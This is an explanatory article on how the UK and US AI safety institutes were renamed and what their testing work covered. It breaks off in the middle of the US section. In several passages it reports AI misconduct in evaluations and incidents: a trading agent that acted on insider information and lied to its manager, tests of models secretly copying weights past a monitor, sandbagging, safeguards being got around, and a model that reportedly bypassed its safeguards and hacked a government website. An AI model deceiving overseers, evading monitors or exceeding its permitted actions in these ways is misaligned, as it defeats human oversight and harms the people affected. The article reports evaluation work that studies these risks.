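# The Renaming of Government AI Safety Institutes: From "Safety" to "Security" and "Standards"

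## The first AI safety institutes and the words in their names, 2023 to January 2025

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Its staff try to find out what a model can do and how it could cause harm, and report to ministers, developers and, in part, the public. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed within a year and joined them in an international network. Most of these offices have no power to regulate, so they depend on companies for access to the models.

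In 2025 the British and American governments, and then the network, dropped "safety" from these names. The British replaced it with "security" and the Americans with "standards and innovation". The Americans renamed their institute again in 2026, after an order to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". How much these changes mattered depends on what the founders meant by "safety" and what the offices were already doing under that name.

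### Two British names before "safety"

The British office began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of data that can do many different tasks; large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are the most familiar kind. The taskforce's purpose was mostly economic. In the UK government press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised to spend the money on model infrastructure and public service procurement, to build "sovereign" national capability and to spread the technology through the economy. Safety was also a goal, partly because ministers wanted businesses and the public to trust the systems enough to adopt them.

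The emphasis moved toward risk over the summer. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair in June, and on 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report gave the reason: better models could worsen cyber and biological threats, and a neutral third party had to test for this so that companies were not assessing their own models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and a practising doctor. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the body's role in evaluating systems that could pose significant risks to "public safety and global security" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). The government thus cited security to explain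 this renaming seventeen months before it put the word in the body's name.

On 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute took on the taskforce's research and evaluation work, while the search for public-sector uses of AI and the strengthening of British AI capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

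The body's work changed with both renamings of 2023. It turned towards risk with the first and dropped the economic half of its remit with the second. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from an American non-profit, described the body as having had "a bevy of names" and one unchanging purpose, to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. That description is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, which was mainly about growth and adoption.

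### An American institute inside a standards agency

The US Department of Commerce announced its own institute in the same week, under an executive order that President Biden had just signed. It put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The institute's first tasks, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), were to help develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination and work on privacy.

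Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, published a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, summarised the risks it covered in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) as ranging from national security and public safety to individual rights. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems to solve. Standards were therefore part of the AI Safety Institute's work well before the word appeared in its name.

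### Evaluations and voluntary testing agreements

Both institutes existed mainly to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four techniques. Automated assessments ask a model large sets of questions to get a quick but shallow measure of its abilities. The institute uses the results to decide where to send its red teams, experts who spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure whether a person with the model gets further in a harmful task than a person with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations test systems that plan and act with some independence, using tools such as a web browser.

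The term has no agreed scope. *Under the radar* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, distinguishes a narrow view, which covers tests of the model and its outputs, from a broader one that includes a deployed system's effects on its users and society. The choice matters particularly for bias, because a model's answers in a laboratory may be a poor guide to what happens when an employer uses it in hiring.

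*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. The institute did not pass or fail models, and Ilott and Leung insisted that its tests were not "government safety certificates". The company that built a model still decided whether to release it.

The institutes relied on voluntary agreements for access to companies' models. At Bletchley, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report). In August 2024, the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks (ANSI, 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute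 Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could in principle stop cooperating without breaking any law.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British approach did not give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers in place of voluntary access. By the UK institute's first anniversary, the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called critical to its power and independence.

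### Safety, security and standards

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether the harm is caused by the system's own failures or by the people who use it. "Safety" is the broadest of the three words. The UK government's 2023 definition covered deliberate and accidental harms, whether to one person or to the whole world, and included physical, psychological, social and economic harm.

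Security is protection against an adversary, but "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from attacks, such as theft or data tampering, or protecting people from adversaries who use AI to attack them. The British definition of "AI security" in 2023 covered only the first. The ambiguity is larger in Chinese, where a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.

Four cases bring out the differences.

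| Case | Safety | Security of the AI system | Security against people who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a company's database by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| A criminal uses a model to write malware | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief steals a model's weights | Only if harm from the model follows | Yes | Only if someone then attacks others with the model |
| An AI system discriminates in hiring | Yes | No | No |

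The deleted database is an accident. If an outsider had planted an instruction that led the agent to delete it, the deletion would also have been a security failure. The malware case is misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Most people would call it a security problem, but the British definitions of 2023 put it under safety, because safety included deliberate harm and AI security covered only attacks on the system. In the theft case, the stolen weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. Stealing them is a breach of security even if the thief never runs the model. Discrimination in hiring has a victim but normally no adversary, so a body that worked only on security would have no obvious reason to look at it.

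Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The database case does not qualify as long as an operator can halt the agent, but it would if the agent copied itself elsewhere and kept working. Under the definitions above, loss of control is a safety matter because it need not involve a human attacker. A government can still place it under "security" by treating the AI system itself as the adversary or by calling any sufficiently large danger a matter of national security. Both uses stretch the word's meaning, and a writer who adopts either should say so.

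Standards are agreed, usually voluntary, methods and requirements for building, measuring or testing a technology. Unlike the other words, "standards" doesn't indicate which harm the work is meant to address. Engineers could write a standard for an agent's database permissions, for storing model weights, or for measuring bias in a hiring tool. An institute with "standards" in its name might therefore work on all four cases or none of them.

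### What "safety" took in

The British institute's founding documents covered safety, security and effects on society. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." The institute's founding paper set four priorities for early evaluations: capabilities that malicious people could exploit, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Under effects on society, it listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to trust in institutions.

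The UK AI Safety Institute did some of this work for the Bletchley summit, testing whether an LLM would give teenagers different career advice depending on their sex or their parents' jobs. The researchers wrote profiles with various interests and hobbies, had the model act as the teenager's friend and asked it for one main career path. In the example they published, the model advised a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents to become a diplomat 93 percent of the time. For a teenager with the same interests but less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13 percent of the time and historian 74 percent. The gap is striking, but it comes from a single example, and the institute cautioned that the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluation research.

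Researchers also demonstrated loss of control in experiments. Apollo Research, a private testing group, set up an LLM as a trading agent for an imaginary company in trouble, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip. The agent traded on the tip 70 percent of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. The experiment tested how the system itself behaved under pressure, with no criminal or thief involved, so neither ordinary sense of "security" would cover it.

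### Security work under the old name

The institute's emphasis shifted early towards security in its second sense, protection against people who use AI to do harm. The founding paper's list of malicious uses had included persuasion and large-scale disinformation. Hogarth reported that by February 2024 the institute's misuse testing concentrated on chemical, biological and offensive cyber capabilities. The institute continued to study effects on society under Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, but the stated focus of that work was how people used AI systems and how using them affected people.

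The first substantial set of results, in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, came out in May 2024. The institute had tested five publicly available models, whose names it withheld:

- **Chemistry and biology.** The models answered more than 600 private questions on knowledge that the institute called "particularly relevant in a security context". Most did about as well as human experts with doctorates or relevant work experience.
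- **Cyber attacks.** The models tried capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver must work through technical obstacles to find a hidden string of text. The best solved more than half of 83 problems for high-school students and made little headway on 12 for university students.
- **Agents.** Two models completed 20 to 40 percent of software tasks that would take a human expert under an hour, and none of the long tasks, some of which would take over four.
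- **Safeguards.** Under the institute's own simple attacks, every model tested complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), a news report, described the focus of this testing as the use of models to undermine national security. That roughly fits three of the four groups, but the agent tests also examined whether models could act in ways that people would struggle to control. Although bias did not appear among the results, the institute had published only a subset and mentioned separate research on how AI affects its users, so the omission is weak evidence that it had dropped the subject.

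Donelan had already given the government's practical reason for the tilt in her letter. Only governments could run national security evaluations, because these required very sensitive knowledge. Universities could study biased career advice but could not easily draw on classified expertise about weapons.

The American institute took a similar course in its second year. On 20 November 2024 it launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it also chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with the National Security Agency taking part under Defense and ten national laboratories under Energy. Together they were to develop new tests and run risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in nuclear and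 radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. One stated aim was to keep adversaries from misusing American technology. NIST did not list discrimination or privacy, both in the previous year's remit, among the taskforce's subjects, but its announcement still presented the whole effort as part of the government's "approach to AI safety".

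## The United Kingdom replaces "safety" with "security", February 2025, and what its institute did next

The British government announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the closing declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Critics saw the two decisions together as a retreat from the 2023 policy. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. The institute has since published enough to test his claim, although it keeps part of its work secret.

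### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and its title had "action" where Bletchley's had "safety". According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity. He announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion and brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas the British had capped their summit at 100 people. Researchers and campaigners still discussed loss of control, but mostly at side events.

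The closing declaration called for an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the BBC that he found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, approved of the refusal, partly because it kept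 open the chance to work closely with American partners.

In *Remarks* (2025), JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the technology should create jobs. He also attacked European rules on online content, arguing that stopping a predator from preying on a child online is very different from stopping adults from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

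Vance thought that governments worried too much about the dangers of AI, whereas British officials complained that the declaration did too little about risks to national security. If that complaint was sincere, renaming the institute was a natural next step.

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so security and innovation went together. He added that the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute.

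The department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed examples of the "serious AI risks with security implications" that the institute would study, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In each example, a person uses AI to harm others. The government's 2023 definition of "AI security" had covered only attacks on AI systems, so "security" had a different meaning in the institute's new name than in its earlier documents.

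Along with the new name, Kyle announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that AI could make easier, including producing sexual images of children. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models, meaning knowledge that can serve both ordinary research and weapons development. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". It would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

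The press release did not mention loss of control. In his speech the same day, Kyle called the subject vital. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Someone who read only the press release could have concluded that the institute was dropping the subject.

On 24 February, Kyle (2025) explained the change again in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He said the new name better reflected priorities that the team had always had. A written statement gives members no chance to question the minister in the chamber. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. The four documents differ on the two most contested points.

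| Document | Bias and free speech | Risks from AI systems themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | No mention |
| Munich speech, 14 February | Its scientists are "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | Loss of control "would be catastrophic" |
| Written statement, 24 February | Its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
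| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | It "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which the department addresses elsewhere | Same wording as the written statement |

The statements on bias differ in small but important ways. "Will not focus" sets a limit on future work, while "doesn't centre" describes existing work and leaves room for some attention to bias. The speech makes a third point, that scientists should not settle a political question. An institute could accept that and still measure whether a model gives different answers to men and women, leaving ministers to decide what to do about the result.

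In the letter and the statement, Kyle named two ways the department dealt with bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and its AI assurance programme, which promotes safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy. He did not claim that either would test frontier models before release, the institute's particular strength.

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The department's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it, not the institute. Anthropic and the government would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and the government hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading companies. When ministers founded the institute in 2023, they gave it the testing and kept the economic work in the department. The two were still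 formally separate, but the department was now seeking business partnerships with companies whose models its own institute tested.

### How others read the change

Kyle promised that the work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Much of the institute's history supports them. Before the renaming, its first advisory board had included senior intelligence officials, its misuse tests had narrowed to weapons and cyber attacks by February 2024, and its May 2024 results had not covered bias.

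A department spokesperson then told UKTN (2025), a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". The claim about bias is hard to accept, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early evaluations, and the institute's researchers had demonstrated biased career advice at Bletchley. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had wanted it to explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The department could fairly have said that bias was no longer a priority by 2024.

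Birtwistle told the same newspaper that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the institute's scope. He doubted that the government still had a plan for a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. He also used Kyle's argument about trust against him, pointing out that biased systems had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warning that the public might turn against AI if the government ignored such risks. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, objected that the decision would leave questions about training data to the largest internet companies.

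Some of the press described a far larger shift than the documents justified. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* declared AI safety dead in a subheading and described the institute as now dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, which leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a move from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting AI-based crime, but the institute had tested other people's systems rather than building its own.

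Other observers thought the remit had grown. MLex, a regulatory news service, ran the headline *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), referring to child sexual abuse material, and its summary described a "broadened role" that went beyond existential risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, saw neither growth nor retreat. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the center's head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow AI risk when it could have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice. Bhatti was not trying to defend Kyle, so her view that the institute was carrying on as before is useful support for his.

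Khlaaf (2025), chief scientist at AI Now, an American research institute critical of the industry, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory to mean that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI inside the defence and security services. Such systems have cyber vulnerabilities, and adversaries may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared that superficial tests would clear the systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. She was worried about the government's own use of AI, whereas Kyle had spoken of hostile states and criminals. The February 2025 documents establish the partnership but do not show that the institute would approve systems for military use.

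The last reading was that the British government was signalling to Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on an international law blog, describes British policy as moving away from AI safety and into line with new American priorities. The timing fits this reading, since rumours were already circulating in Paris, according to CSIS, that the American institute would soon drop "safety" too. The vocabulary also fits. Vance had distinguished protecting children from official control of speech, and three days later Kyle said the institute's work would cover child sexual abuse but not freedom of speech. The institute had studied disinformation as a possible misuse of AI but had no role in policing speech, so Kyle's disclaimer seems to respond more to a suspicion than to anything the institute had done.

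All of this is circumstantial. The government had announced its plan to ban AI tools for making child abuse images before Munich, and the shift toward national security began under Sunak, when Joe Biden was president. Kyle's warning about losing control of AI was also unlikely to please Vance, who told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The American government may well have influenced the choice and timing of the word, but the evidence that it changed the institute's research is much weaker.

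### The research agenda of May 2025

The renamed AI Security Institute set out its plans in *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six risk areas. Three concern misuse: cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse. A fourth, autonomous systems, covers loss of control. The other two, societal resilience and human influence, deal with effects on people and society.

The institute chose subjects that could cause "severe and widespread harm or pose threats to national security". Because a subject had to meet only one of these criteria, the institute could include dangers that no security service would normally handle, such as disruption of the labour market. The agenda also kept the word "safety", describing the institute as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research".

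### Misuse

Work on cyber attacks expanded quickly, and by the time of the agenda the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. Automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so the institute also used "expert probing", in which specialists in security and AI work with a model to find the upper limit of its capabilities.

The AI Security Institute published its main results in December 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. To track progress in cyber skills, its researchers estimated how long each task would take a human expert, then found the task length at which models succeeded 50 percent of the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. On apprentice-level tasks, the average success rate rose from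 just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. During 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

Most of these tasks test a single skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to get through a network step by step. In May 2025 the institute planned to build cyber ranges, which are simulated company or industrial networks where an AI agent must carry out a whole sequence of actions. By December it listed cyber ranges among its methods. Success on a range is stronger evidence of danger than success on an isolated task, though a simulation may lack the defenders and monitoring of a real company.

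In biology, the institute tested whether AI helps people without scientific training write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. One group could use frontier models and the other only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if, hypothetically, one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, a little over half would have succeeded with the models. The effect is large even at the low end of the interval, but it concerns written protocols, which a novice would still have to carry out in a laboratory.

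The safeguards meant to block such requests improved unevenly. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times more effort to get around the safeguards of one model than those of another released six months earlier, but they found weaknesses in every system they tested. The same line of research covers attacks on the AI systems, such as planting harmful examples in their training data or hidden instructions in the material they read, so the institute was working on both ordinary meanings of "AI security".

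Criminal misuse was the newest of the misuse subjects, and it has the least public documentation. The institute and its government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling money without auditors noticing. Staff reworded the requests many times and put them to various models. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The institute acknowledged that the tests covered only single requests in text and measured only whether a model complied. The tests could not show whether an answer would help a criminal more than a web search would.

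UKTN reported in July 2025 that the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the team's work, five months after Kyle launched it. Child sexual abuse material had been prominent in the Munich announcement, but the agenda described it as an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring. The list of tested domains in the introduction to the Trends Report has no separate entry for criminal misuse. The team may have done more in private with the Home Office and the police, but its published output does not match its prominence in the announcement.

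Secrecy affects the weapons work too. The institute left the details of dual-use science out of its agenda and said that its methods were too sensitive to publish in full. Before the Trends Report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Any count of its publications therefore understates the share of its work that concerns security. The secrecy also leaves Khlaaf's concern about defence unresolved. The armed forces' own use of AI is not among the agenda's six risk areas, but a government would also be least likely to publish that kind of work.

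The AI Security Institute was more open about foreign models than Kyle had suggested. By October 2026 its home page featured a comparison of the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

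### Loss of control

The institute's work on loss of control grew after the name change, which suggests that "security" did not mean only protection against human adversaries. The institute had begun this work under the old name, when it advertised on Wired-Gov, a site that carries public-sector announcements, for someone to build a loss-of-control team with a focus on systems that copy or improve themselves.

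In 2025 the institute built 50 tests of self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself across the internet without help. Researchers divided self-replication into the smaller skills it would require and designed tasks for each, often on imitation websites and networks. In one task, the system had to finish a legitimate job while secretly copying a model's weights to an outside location, and a second language model monitored it for signs of the theft.

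The Trends Report put the success rate on self-replication evaluations at 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025. The tests used simplified versions of the real task, so these rates do not show how often a model would succeed in practice. The tests also measured only ability, and the institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate of their own accord. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, would make the institute's main product, its test results, less reliable. Models sometimes managed it when researchers asked them to, but the institute had not seen them attempt it spontaneously.

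In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote on the LessWrong forum that it studies AI systems that pursue a harmful course by themselves and "are not under human control". It warned that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The institute then set up the Alignment Project to pay outside researchers to look for remedies. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, a notice for grant applicants, lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic organisations among the other backers. When the first grantees joined in February 2026, the AI Security Institute put the total funding at £27 million.

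The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the project as research into how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. The institute turned these familiar safety questions into security questions, in line with its new name, by treating the AI system as the adversary.

### Effects on society

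The institute described societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025", although critics expected it to abandon such subjects that year. Its staff planned to track how people and organisations use AI and to look for large-scale dangers, including overreliance, unstable markets, changes in employment and failures in critical infrastructure. To find out what tasks AI agents were performing, the institute analysed 177,000 tools that agents use and published the analysis in March 2026. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Engineer* (2026) shows that a Societal Impacts team was still recruiting in June of that year.

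The institute also continued to study how AI systems influence people, including through deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots, and subtle steering that users do not notice. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective chats with a second player and tries to work out that player's gender. The second player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. A person or an AI system can take either role. Over repeated rounds, researchers can measure how well the system reads and misleads people without exposing anyone to real fraud.

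Persuasion became one of the institute's most visible subjects. *Science* published a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, and the institute featured it on its home page. The Trends Report found that models had become more persuasive while more people were using AI to research political issues. It also found that more than a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Political persuasion is close to free speech, which Kyle had ruled out as a subject, but the researchers could measure how much a chatbot changes someone's opinion without judging whether the opinion was acceptable.

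Bias, however, disappeared as a named subject. Neither of the agenda's two society areas lists discrimination among its risks. The career-advice test shown at Bletchley, for example, had compared the answers given to different groups of teenagers. The 2025 agenda again included career advice from AI, along with advice on health and relationships, but the question was now whether the advice helped or harmed the user's wellbeing. Such a study could find that the average user benefits but miss that poorer teenagers get worse advice.

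Birtwistle was therefore right about bias, but his wider fear about harms to people and society proved only partly justified. The institute's published work gives little support to the idea that it became a cyber-defence agency. Kyle's promise that its work would not change was true of most of the programme, apart from growth, but the programme did lose a subject that the founding paper had named.

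### Voluntary access and new money

The renaming did not change the institute's legal status. In 2024 the government had planned to put it on a statutory footing, and Kyle had told technology companies that a coming bill would make it an "arm's length government body", eWeek reported. In October 2026 the institute still described itself as a directorate of the department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also noted that it still had no legal power to compel companies to share models, and judged that this voluntary arrangement had come under threat.

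On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, as part of a package for the coming budget. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the package also included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, £60 million for an AI-based cyber shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The main priorities were biology and cyber defence, as they had been in Munich.

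Yet *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described the plan as funding for "artificial intelligence safety", and the incidents behind the plan would fit "safety" at least as well as "security". Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

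## The United States replaces "safety institute" with "standards and innovation", January to June 2025

President Trump revoked the order behind the US AI Safety Institute on his first day in office, but the institute kept its name for another four and a half months. In that time its director left, most of its staff faced possible dismissal, and its research partners received a new agreement that omitted the words "AI safety". On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the testing in his announcement dated from the Biden administration, but the tasks concerning foreign governments and foreign AI were largely new.

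### The orders of January 2025

Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking Biden's order. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which he signed on 20 January, revoked 78 orders and memoranda at once. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list, between orders on COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions over the West Bank.

He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, which are presidential directives to federal agencies, and to recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. One of them, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), had set out the institute's tasks in detail three months earlier. By the end of his first day, Trump had revoked one of the two documents behind the institute's work and ordered a review of the other.

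On 23 January, Trump issued a replacement for Biden's order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The new order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and asked for an action plan within 180 days. His advisers were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

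Neither order mentioned the institute. It stayed open, but officials now had instructions under which they could change or close it.

### A departing director and feared cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the post. She had overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the institute's work with its foreign counterparts, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She had also helped to write Biden's AI order while advising him on economic policy, according to Whitford (2025) in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*. Her departure created new uncertainty about the institute's future, according to the South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* (2025). No one from the institute joined the American delegation to the Paris summit the following week, where Vice President Vance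 spoke dismissively of AI safety.

On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the cuts could be fatal to the institute because they targeted employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year in a federal job. The institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation. The NIST office that handled semiconductor subsidies faced the same problem. The institute was therefore at risk whether or not anyone in the administration objected to AI safety.

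Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run ANSI, so NIST had no permanent director to defend it. Outside groups did so instead. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), published in March, argued that rushing untrustworthy models to market would scare customers away rather than establish American leadership. Much of the case for the institute already rested on competition and leadership months before the government renamed it.

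Lutnick, whom the Senate confirmed on 18 February, had spoken favorably of NIST at his hearing three weeks earlier, calling it "an essential hub of knowledge" and singling out its understanding of AI. He also praised the American approach to cybersecurity, which relies more on standards than on regulation, and wanted a similar "light-touch model" for AI. Standards, which would appear in the institute's next name, were already central to his plans. "Set those standards so the world heeds our standards," he said, as Meyer reported.

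### A new agreement for research partners

The vocabulary changed first somewhere less visible, in instructions to the institute's partners. NIST had founded a consortium alongside the institute in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could help measure AI safety. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the institute's partners had received new instructions. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reprints the story, which quotes parts of the instructions.

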